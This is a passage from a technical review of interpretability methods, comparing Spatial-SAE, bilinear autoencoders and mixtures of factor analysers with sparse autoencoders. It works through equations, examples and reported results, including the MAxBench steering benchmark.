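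The study's remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. The encoder estimates the first part from the neighbouring patches alone, and training penalises differences in this part between neighbours. The second part describes what remains, such as edges and small objects, and is trained with a penalty that favours local contrast.

On artificial images with known concepts, Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. These images contained the mixture of smooth regions and local details that the method is designed for, though the researchers did not generate them from its exact assumptions. On real photographs, the researchers measured how well the best latent for each labelled class detected that class, relative to a supervised linear probe. Spatial-SAE raised this score from 57.5% to 65.4% for top-k SAEs. A language model that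 was not told which method had produced the heat maps also rated Spatial-SAE's latents as more consistent.

Reconstruction got worse, especially for fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the picture and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. The researchers argue that concepts mostly lie in the slow patterns, which is reasonable for grass and ceilings but less so for small objects.

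These heat maps can have holes even when a concept has a single direction, because a competing latent can activate in place of the concept's own latent on some patches. A model built for curved concepts would therefore not necessarily fill the holes. Spatial-SAE would not represent a circle as one unit, because its atoms are still single directions.

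## Bilinear autoencoders and quadratic latents

An SAE needs several latents to cover a circle because each latent has only one direction. The latents of a bilinear autoencoder are quadratic, so a single latent can respond to a whole plane or a larger subspace. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained bilinear autoencoders on a small language model in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* and applied it to the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

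### A linear factorisation of products

The model does not reconstruct the activation x. It reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product xᵢxⱼ. For x = (2, 1), the rows of this matrix are (4, 2) and (2, 1). The method has three steps:

1. Give each latent a symmetric matrix Wᵢ with d rows and d columns.
2. Compute the code as zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, which multiplies every product in xxᵀ by the matching entry of Wᵢ and adds up the results.
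3. Reconstruct xxᵀ as z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₘWₘ.

The atoms are now matrices, which form the columns of a dictionary D when flattened into vectors of d² numbers. The encoder z = Dᵀ(xxᵀ) and the reconstruction xxᵀ ≈ Dz have the same form as PCA. Both maps are linear in the entries of xxᵀ, although the code z is quadratic in the activation x.

Suppose there are two atoms, each with a single 1, in the top left corner of one and the bottom right corner of the other. For x = (2, 1), the code is (4, 1), and the reconstruction has the correct diagonal but zeros in place of the two 2s. The squared error is 8 out of 25. A third atom with 1/√2 in both off-diagonal positions removes the error. Exact reconstruction thus takes three atoms for two-dimensional activations, and would take 524,800 for the 1,024-dimensional activations of this Qwen model. Dooms and colleagues use 8,192, so their autoencoder,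 unlike an SAE of that size, cannot reconstruct everything even without a sparsity penalty.

Storing 8,192 such matrices in full would take 8.6 billion numbers, so the researchers build them from a shared stock of vector pairs:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

(Only the symmetric part of this sum affects the code.) They also avoid computing the reconstruction, because its squared error expands to

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

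where K holds the inner products between the atoms. In the example with two atoms, K is the identity matrix and the formula gives 17 − 34 + 25 = 8, as before. Training takes about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The sparsity penalty is the reverse of Hoyer's sparseness measure, applied to the values one latent takes across a batch of tokens. It is 0 if the latent is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Shrinking all the values does not lower it. But nothing sets small values to exactly zero, so a typical token has a small non-zero value on almost every latent.

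The main attraction of the method is that the weights alone determine when a latent is large. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1, and the code can be written as

zᵢ = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where the eigenvalues λ may have either sign. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the latent's rank. This formula holds for every possible activation, so a researcher can study a latent without running any text through the model. Adding two latents gives another quadratic latent with the matrix W₁ + W₂, whereas the sum of two ReLU latents is generally not a ReLU latent. The weights cannot tell a researcher what a latent means, though, or which part of its region real activations occupy. Both questions still require text.

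*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al.) puts the polynomial terms in the decoder instead. In the paper's example, an additive decoder cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee" merely occurring together. Bilinear autoencoders keep the decoder linear, but they reconstruct xxᵀ rather than x.

### Half-spaces, slabs, ellipsoids and hyperboloids

Four latents in two dimensions show the difference between the regions. The last four columns give each latent's value at a particular point.

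| Latent | Formula | Where the value exceeds 1 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | ReLU(x₁) | To the right of the line x₁ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Squared projection | x₁² | On both sides of the strip from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | x₁² + x₂² | Outside the circle of radius 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Difference | x₁² − x₂² | To the left of one branch of a hyperbola and to the right of the other | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

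In higher dimensions, the SAE latent's region is a half-space, and the strip becomes a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. Dooms and colleagues call the squared projection a slab detector, although the latent is weak inside the slab. Sums of squared projections with unequal weights give ellipsoids, and differences give hyperboloids.

The difference of squares detects one direction occurring without the other, as Dooms and colleagues say. They describe the sum of squares as a detector for both occurring together, but it behaves more like "or", since it is already 4 at (2, 0). The product x₁x₂ is a better detector for both because it is 4 at (2, 2) and 0 at (2, 0), although it is also 4 at (−2, −2). It can also be written as a difference of squares, ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

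They also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones. With 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of ½, a random activation of length 1 exceeds the threshold about 10⁵⁶ times less often if the latent is squared. This depends on applying the same threshold to two different scales, since a square above ½ requires a projection above 0.71 in size. If both latents had that cutoff on the projection, the squared one would be active twice as often, because it responds to both positive and negative projections.

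A rank-one latent with the matrix wwᵀ has the value (w · x)², so it is non-negative without a ReLU. The atoms wwᵀ are also more additive than those of an SAE. The inner product of two atoms is (w₁ · w₂)², which is never negative, and atoms cannot cancel on the diagonal of xxᵀ. Their off-diagonal entries can still cancel, as the 1 and −1 do in the atoms built from (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Latents of higher rank can be negative, as the difference in the table shows. Some latents trained as rank-one can also be negative, because the researchers' code uses separate vectors l and r for each latent and computes its value as (l · x)(r · x). For example, l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) give x₁x₂, whose symmetric matrix has rank two. The guarantee of non-negativity therefore applies to the idealised model, in which l and r are equal.

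The sum in the table equals 1 at every point of the unit circle, so one quadratic latent can respond to all seven weekdays, whereas an SAE with non-negative latents would need at least three. Because the value is the same for every day, identifying the day requires projecting x onto the latent's two eigenvectors, a linear step with signed results. One latent is also not enough to reconstruct the circle, because it accounts for only half the squared norm of xxᵀ. The rest requires two more latents, x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂, which are each negative on half the circle.

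### Atomic, composite and quadratic dictionaries

How freely the latents may combine vector pairs depends on the matrix C. Dooms and colleagues compare three versions:

- **Atomic.** Each latent uses one pair of its own. In the idealised model its matrix is wwᵀ.
- **Composite.** Latents share 16,384 pairs, but only 0.1% of the entries of C may be non-zero. That is about 16 pairs per latent on average, and training decides how to distribute them.
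- **Quadratic.** C has no such restriction, so a latent can mix all the pairs.

Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic version. The researchers take this as evidence that concepts occupy several dimensions. The order alone is weak evidence, because every atomic dictionary is also a composite one, and every composite dictionary is also a quadratic one. With perfect training and no sparsity penalty, no data could reverse the order. Comparing the size of the gaps with those for random data with the same mean and covariance would be more informative.

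As a baseline they used a top-k SAE with 32 active latents. It reconstructs x, so its error needs a correction before the comparison. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the corrected error is that of x̂x̂ᵀ as an approximation of xxᵀ. When x and x̂ both have length 1 and the ordinary squared error is s, this comes to

2s − ½s²

An error of 0.2 becomes 0.38, so the correction roughly doubles small errors. The reported results come from an exact formula that allows x̂ to have any length. After the correction, the bilinear autoencoders had lower errors than the SAE in most layers and versions. The results on Gemma 3 1B were similar. On Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have twice as many dimensions, all the methods did much worse with the same number of latents.

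The correction puts the errors on the same scale, but the SAE was still trained on a different target. The SAE also describes each token with 32 numbers, while the bilinear autoencoder uses all 8,192. In an earlier experiment, Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest latents for each token and needed more than 500 to compete with their other bilinear autoencoders, so low error does not mean that the code for a single token is short enough to read.

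### Ranks and shapes in Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues examined the eigenvalues at layer 18 to see how many dimensions the latents use. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, and many needed fewer, though a minority were more complicated. Most latents in the quadratic version had full rank. The researchers conclude that low-dimensional latents do not emerge unless the model requires them.

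The constraint partly explains the composite result, because a latent with 16 pairs cannot have a rank above 32, which is already low compared with 1,024. The finding that five dimensions are usually enough is more informative, but a rank above one does not show that a latent represents a curve or surface. The researchers often found non-orthogonal directions sharing a latent, and these may be separate linear concepts.

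They published an interactive viewer for all 8,192 composite latents, trained on about 64 million tokens. It projects activations onto the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so any visible shape is present in the activations themselves. The examples they discuss include the following:

- Latent 1972 responds to references to the United States, with small clusters for each token of "U.S."
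- Latent 2753 places uses of the word "drug" between common addictions, such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.
- Latent 3021 separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next.

The last of these latents is positive in one case and negative in the other, whereas a squared projection can never be negative. Qwen processes "in" before the next token is available, so this latent would have to reflect the model's prediction of that token. It is less clear that the other two are beyond a linear method. Several SAE latents could cover the clusters of latent 1972, although they would not show that the clusters belong together.

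### Stable subspaces and the search for true latents

Bilinear autoencoders can be compared through their weights, without any text. The global comparison uses the complete map from xxᵀ to its reconstruction. If two autoencoders have the maps A and A′, their similarity is

2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

where ⟨A, A′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A second measure pairs the latents one to one, as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs, and calculates how much of the similarity this pairing preserves.

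Individual latents agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, but the subspaces they spanned agreed above 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and Gauderis had found the same pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, where autoencoders trained from different random seeds had a global similarity of over 99%. Global similarity was considerably lower between the densest and sparsest autoencoders, so the penalty also affects the subspace.

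The 15–50% is not comparable with the share of latents that two SAEs have in common, because it comes from changing the penalty rather than the seed and measures similarity between matrices. For two rank-one atoms, this similarity is the square of the cosine similarity, so a pair that just reaches the usual matching threshold of 0.7 scores 0.49. The 2026 formula for global similarity is also a problem because it has K in place of A, and K contains only inner products between an autoencoder's own latents. If the latents within each of two autoencoders were nearly perpendicular, their K matrices would be similar even if the autoencoders spanned different subspaces. The 2025 formula uses A and is presumably the intended one.

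The stable subspace is not very surprising, because with unrestricted atoms and no sparsity penalty, training a bilinear autoencoder amounts to uncentered PCA on the products. This determines the best subspace but not the atoms within it, because of rotation ambiguity. The penalty therefore selects the latents, and changing the penalty changes them. Atomic latents can vary less, because each is a rank-one matrix and mixing two of these usually gives a matrix of rank two. This fits the finding that composite latents varied the most.

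High agreement also does not show that the subspace reflects anything the network learned. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic methods still found plausible descriptions for many of the latents. Activations of a random network would also have a best subspace for their products, and bilinear autoencoders might well agree on it. Dooms and colleagues included an untrained autoencoder in their comparison, but an untrained language model would be a more relevant control.

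They conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable, provided it reconstructs the activations about as well. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness to the network, then choosing the explanation with the shortest description. This gives a reason to prefer composite latents to quadratic ones, because five eigenvectors contain 5,120 numbers, whereas a full symmetric matrix contains 524,800. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is harder to apply to descriptions in words, because their length depends on what the reader already knows.

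Work on SAEs gives mixed support for abandoning the search for true latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the atoms of other SAEs and found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task if no better method is found. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximation among several.

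By contrast, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize agreement between runs. With suitable design choices, they reached an average correlation of 0.80 between the matched latents of top-k SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70m. With 64 active latents per token, about 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so most were not just different directions from a shared subspace. With 256 active latents, only 3.4% were stable, partly because most latents were rarely or never active.

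Individual latents can thus be reproducible under some methods and settings, and the instability of bilinear latents does not prove that the network has no preferred units. Dooms and Gauderis argue that for their models, agreement on the latents as a whole matters more than agreement on individual ones, because latents can be rotated and combined without leaving the class of quadratic forms. This is true of the reconstruction, but the ranks and the named examples depend on the particular latents, since mixing several rank-one latents can produce one of high rank. The shared subspace is therefore more reliable than the finding that a typical latent needs five dimensions.

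### What the method gives up

The matrix xxᵀ is the same for x and −x, so a squared latent responds equally to both ends of a direction. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when a network uses both ends for one concept, because an SAE would need two latents for it. If the ends represent opposites, such as hot and cold, the latent does not distinguish them. Cammarata found it necessary to separate the positive and negative sides of a direction when reading neurons.

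The lost sign can hide structure completely. In the four points from the discussion of PCA, (−2, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (2, 1), the first coordinate determines the second. If a coin flip decides the sign of the second coordinate instead, the products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² keep the same distribution. In both data sets they are (4, 2, 1) a quarter of the time, (4, −2, 1) another quarter and (0, 0, 1) half the time. No bilinear autoencoder can distinguish the two data sets, although a ReLU autoencoder can.

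This example is the worst case. xxᵀ determines x up to sign, and many networks' activations share a large component that prevents x and −x from both occurring. Adding a constant coordinate of 1 to every activation would also solve the problem, because the products would then include x itself. Dooms and Gauderis mention bias terms as future work, but as a way to steer latents towards known shapes.

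The reconstruction of xxᵀ is also usually not of the form x̂x̂ᵀ for any vector x̂, so researchers cannot put it straight back into the network to measure how much performance remains. They could take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and choose a sign, but this adds more error.

Removing the limits on C improves reconstruction but produces latents that have hundreds of dimensions and are no easier to interpret than the original activation. Quadratic forms are still a small step beyond linear ones, and a later section shows how unrestricted maps can find almost anything.

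The published examples probably make the latents look more interpretable than they are. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and displayed the most interesting. About half had some non-linear structure, but most concepts were linear. One of the first four latents in their dictionary, shown as a less selective sample, responded to words like "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. The 2026 paper also shows six latents chosen by index, after skipping two that were active on most tokens. About 10% of latents are active on most tokens. Two of the six looked mainly linear and the other four formed clusters. The viewer deliberately samples more of the activations far from zero, which makes shapes easier to see but harder to tell how common those shapes are.

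No one has yet changed one of these latents and measured the effect on the model's output. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a latent removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Dooms and Gauderis say on their *Bilinear Autoencoders* project page that much work remains to verify the method, and the 2026 paper names causal ablation as the most useful next step.

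That paper also suggests that the latents' geometry could guarantee that steering stays on a concept's manifold, but the weights alone cannot guarantee this. If a concept occupies only part of a circle, a quadratic latent has the same value on the occupied and empty parts, so steering can move an activation into the empty part without changing the latent. Researchers would still need data to know where the model's activations normally lie.

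## Mixtures of factor analysers and local regions of activation space

A mixture of factor analysers models where a network's activations normally lie, which the weights of a quadratic latent cannot show. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such mixtures to two language models and presented the results at ICML, a machine learning conference. (Three of the researchers, Shafran, Geiger and Geva, also carried out the semi-NMF study of MLP neurons.)

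### From one factor analyser to many

Factor analysis is an old statistical method related to PCA. After subtracting the mean, it treats each activation as

x = Wz + ε

The columns of W, called loadings, act as atoms, and there are far fewer of them than dimensions of x. The entries of z are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise ε is independent across coordinates, and its variance can differ between them. The covariance of x is WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

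PCA has no separate noise term. Suppose two coordinates with variance 1 rise and fall together, while a third has variance 10 and is unrelated to them. PCA's first atom points along the third coordinate, which varies most. A factor analyser with one loading treats the third coordinate as noise and uses the loading for the two that move together.

In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) combined several factor analysers, one for each part of the data. An activation belongs to region k with probability πₖ, and within that region

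x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centroid. The density of the activations is then

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), with Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where N(x | μ, C) is the normal density with mean μ and covariance C. Using only a few loadings keeps the model small. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a full covariance matrix would take 8.4 million numbers per region, whereas ten loadings take 40,960.

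Two quantities describe an activation:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

ẑₖ(x) = WₖᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

The first is the responsibility of region k, the probability that x came from it. The second gives the local coordinates, the expected value of z if x did come from that region. Together they give the reconstruction

x̂ = Σ rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ(x))

This has the familiar form Dz, where the atoms in D are all the centroids and loadings, and the code z contains every rₖ and rₖẑₖ. As in an SAE, only the reconstruction step is linear.

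Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Through the LENS* that responsibilities identify an activation's region and local coordinates give its position within that region. Responsibilities are non-negative and sum to one, but they are not amounts of a concept. Two responsibilities of ½ mean that either region could have produced the activation, whereas two active SAE latents both contribute to it. Local coordinates can have either sign, and they are defined only up to rotation because rotating a region's loadings leaves WₖWₖᵀ unchanged. The data can therefore determine a region's subspace but not its individual loadings.

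### A path with a corner

Suppose activations in two dimensions follow a path from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then up to (4, 4). One region can cover each straight stretch. The first has centroid (2, 0) and loading (1, 0), and the second has centroid (4, 2) and loading (0, 1). Let the regions be equally common and the noise variance be ¼ in each coordinate. The local coordinates are 0.8(x₁ − 2) and 0.8(x₂ − 2), because the model treats a fifth of each deviation as noise.

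| Activation | r₁ | r₂ | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | −1.6 | (2.00, 0.00) |
| (3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.8 | −1.6 | (2.85, 0.02) |
| (3, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.8 | (3.40, 0.60) |
| (4, 2) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0 | (4.00, 2.00) |

The point (3, 1) is halfway between the two centroids. Any linear map, even with a constant added, would place the point's reconstruction halfway between the centroids' reconstructions, at (3, 1). The mixture gives (3.4, 0.6), which is closer to the path. Each region's calculation is linear, so the non-linearity comes entirely from the responsibilities, which change as the activation moves from one region to the other.

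A mixture with more regions can follow a smooth curve. With negligible noise, seven regions with one loading each, or 14 vectors in total, can follow a circle of radius 1 to within 0.05. On the same circle, an SAE with 14 atoms and one active latent would have errors of up to 0.22. But Shafran and colleagues did not test their mixtures on a known curve such as the weekday circle, so their evidence that regions capture curved concepts is indirect.

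### What the regions contained

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each of two layers in each model, they trained three mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations. They initialised the centroids with K-means, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to increase the likelihood of the data. Mixtures initialised with random centroids took longer to train and fit the data worse.

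Ghahramani and Hinton explain that fitting centroids and loadings together has an advantage over clustering first, because the shape of a region can influence which points belong to it. Clustering first still captures a lot of local structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted PCA with 16 atoms in each. Projecting each activation onto up to 16 of these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance in new data, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PCA with 256 atoms. Both methods could use up to 256 directions per activation, but the local one chose them from 4,096, so some improvement was to be expected. The local method also combined several clusters, which a mixture of factor analysers seldom does.

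Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of the regions, using 25 typical contexts for each. Narrow regions contained a single word or pattern, such as "National". Broad regions covered a theme, such as film genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The researchers suggest that Gemma groups activations mainly by token and Llama mainly by meaning.

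GPT-5-mini also judged whether each end of a loading reflected meaning or form, such as capitalisation. Loadings in broad regions more often reflected meaning. This result is less certain, because human annotators agreed perfectly on which regions were broad but only weakly on whether loadings reflected meaning or form (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

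Interventions gave similar results. Moving an activation towards the centroid of the "National" region promoted words such as "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship". Adding single loadings promoted narrower groups of words, including ones related to sports leagues and government committees. In a Gemma region for the word "developing", different loadings promoted words related to symptoms, countries and drug research. Shafran and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence, since individual loadings are arbitrary. A second training run could find the same subspace with loadings that mix these themes.

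### Are the pieces easier to read than SAE latents?

A mixture usually describes an activation with two terms, the centroid μₖ and the local offset Wₖẑₖ, whereas an SAE adds up many latents. Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures of 8,000 regions with published SAEs on 50 activations per method. On average, 75% of the active SAE latents were not interpretable from the context. A language model judged each latent by whether its Neuronpedia description related to the token and its surroundings, and these judgements agreed substantially with 100 human annotations (kappa of 0.61).

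To judge the local offset, graduate students compared the activation's nearest neighbours in the region's subspace with the points farthest away. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was weak or absent in the distant points. The researchers then divided the total length of the interpretable terms by the total length of all terms. This fraction averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

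The gap is hard to interpret because the two methods faced different tests. An SAE latent failed if its published description was wrong or too narrow, even if the latent was meaningful. Descriptions based on the strongest activations often fit weak ones poorly, as with Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent. The measure also gives more weight to longer terms. If a centroid has length 9 and the offset length 3, an interpretable centroid gives a score of 0.75 even if the offset is uninterpretable. Centroids include the layer's average activation, whereas an SAE can put that average in its constant term b, which the measure leaves out. A fairer test would check, for both methods, whether activations with similar codes share a concept.

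The shorter description did not always reduce accuracy. The table gives the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The SAEs had about 65,000 atoms for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 centroids | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
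| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower errors in every setting, but their figures show two layers where the largest mixture did better. The result for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious because even K-means had a much lower error than the SAE there, so that SAE was probably a poor match for these activations. The comparison between the mixtures and K-means is more reliable. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture of the same size, which shows that the local subspaces reduce the error.

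### Locating a variable

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixtures could isolate information that a model uses, with two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In RAVEL, this information is the continent, country or language associated with an entity, and in MCQA it is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A method must find the part of the activation that carries this information, and intervening on that part must change the model's behaviour as predicted.

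A supervised procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) selected which of the mixtures' centroids and loadings to intervene on. The benchmark evaluates SAEs in the same way. The supervised baselines were DBM by itself and DAS, which learns a subspace for each variable. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
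| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, DBM on five and DAS on two. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on each benchmark's own training data instead of using the large ones described above. They tried 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported results for the best settings. The SAEs had been trained on general text, so part of the mixtures' advantage over them may come from the training data.

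It is also unclear how much the division into regions contributed. A single factor analyser with the same number of loadings as one region did as well as the mixture on RAVEL, but reached only about 35% on MCQA for both models. Using only the centroids lowered Gemma's MCQA score from 80% to 39%, so the mixture needed its loadings too. Shafran and colleagues conclude that more complex tasks require local structure, but PCA, which has no regions, scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single factor analyser may instead have failed on MCQA because it had too few directions.

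### Steering towards a place

SAE steering usually adds a multiple of an atom to the activation. With a mixture, researchers can instead move the activation part of the way to a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

The centroid is a position where activations occur, so moving towards it avoids the overshooting described earlier for weekdays. Moving halfway from Tuesday to Monday leaves the activation at 0.9 times the days' distance from the centre of the circle, instead of 1.8 times.

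Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centroids or latents for each method and layer and used them to steer the models' continuations of "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for concept and fluency, as in the semi-NMF study. The mixtures beat both the SAEs and difference-in-means in most settings. Their median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, did better than the mixtures and the SAEs.

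The gain came from higher concept scores, as fluency was slightly lower on average. In layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture's fluency averaged 0.86, compared with 1.00 for the SAE. In a separate test on that layer, the mixture's mean score fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when the centroid was added instead of moving towards it. The SAE averaged 0.195 with its better intervention, which is much closer to the mixture's 0.24 than the doubled median suggests.

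Later studies found similar advantages over SAEs. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 1.40 for mixtures and 0.99 for SAEs on Gemma-3-1B. A single factor analyser fitted to examples of each concept scored higher than both, at 1.58. Kachko and colleagues trained mixtures with 8,192 regions on two models that process images and text. Moving activations towards a centroid steered these models better than difference-in-means or an SAE in most conditions.

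The regions also showed in which layers images and text mix. Kachko and colleagues called a region mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% of its activations. LLaVA-1.5-7B had no mixed regions in layer 8 and 472 in layer 29, including one for rockets and space launches. Qwen3-VL-8B had 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27. The earlier mixing in Qwen3-VL fits the models' designs, because Qwen3-VL feeds visual information into several early layers while LLaVA adds it only at the input.

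### One region per activation

Users have to choose the number of regions and the number of loadings. Ghahramani and Hinton suggested trying several values and comparing the likelihood of held-out data. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal later described a version that can determine both automatically, with a different number of loadings for each region. Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten loadings as a compromise between detail and the amount of computation. A region for one word in a fixed phrase may need fewer, and one for a broad theme may need more.

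A concept can also spread over several regions, as it can over several SAE latents. In Llama, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings formed a neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and asked GPT-5-mini whether each one's three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. Distance between centroids is thus a useful but imperfect guide to which regions belong together, though they report no rate for randomly chosen regions.

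The most serious limitation is that a mixture assigns each activation to one region, whereas a dictionary can represent it as a sum of several concepts. Covering every combination of a day and a month would take 84 of the landmarks that Bhalla and colleagues analysed. A mixture can cover these combinations with seven regions, one per day, if each uses two of its loadings for a circle of months. But each region would have to learn that circle separately, and the model would not identify the seven circles as the same concept. With several more concepts in the same activation, ten loadings would soon be too few.

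Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this limitation on artificial data in which each point was a sum of positions on several known shapes. The mixture recovered about 38% of each shape's variance, a top-k SAE about 53%, and their own block-sparse featurizers 93–97%. Block-sparse featurizers group atoms into blocks, activate a few blocks at a time and add up the results, with coefficients of either sign inside each block. When Fel and colleagues allowed the mixture's subspaces to add up in the same way, it recovered the shapes much better. The data followed the additive assumption behind block-sparse featurizers, so the test shows what a mixture loses if activations are sums of this kind, but not how closely a language model's activations fit that description.

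## A steering benchmark for lines, flat subspaces and curves

Researchers have described concepts in activation space as single directions, local regions and curves, but have usually tested each shape differently. In *MAxBench*, published in September 2026, Appapogu and colleagues used one steering test to compare ten methods. They chose concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. They ran the test on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (1 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 3.5 (4 billion).

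### From a shape to a score

For each value of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end in that value, such as a sentence about the Great Pyramid that ends in "Egypt". The researchers removed the last word and recorded the activation where the model is about to predict it. Each method then used these activations to locate the concept. To check that the results did not depend on particular examples, they repeated the procedure while withholding different values, and sometimes a whole category such as reptiles.

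The steering test has three steps:

1. Draw a random point s from the shape.
2. Give the model an instruction that has nothing to do with the concept, and move its activation part of the way to s, just as Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards centroids. The move gets weaker as the model writes, which helps the text stay fluent.
3. Repeat this with 30 points for each of five instructions, which gives 150 outputs.

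A language model scores each output from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. A fourth score, diversity, measures how evenly the outputs cover the concept. If a share pᵢ of the mentions goes to value i, the evenness is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where n is the number of possible values, or the number of outputs if nobody can list all the values. For weekdays, the diversity score is twice this number. For animals and other concepts with categories, it is the sum of the evenness across values and the evenness across categories. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four scores, so it also runs from 0 to 2.

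A method that makes the model mention only Monday gets a final score of zero, however fluent the text. If the outputs mention three days equally often and are otherwise perfect, the diversity score is 1.13 and the final score is 1.68. A method can therefore score fairly high even when its outputs never mention four of the seven days.

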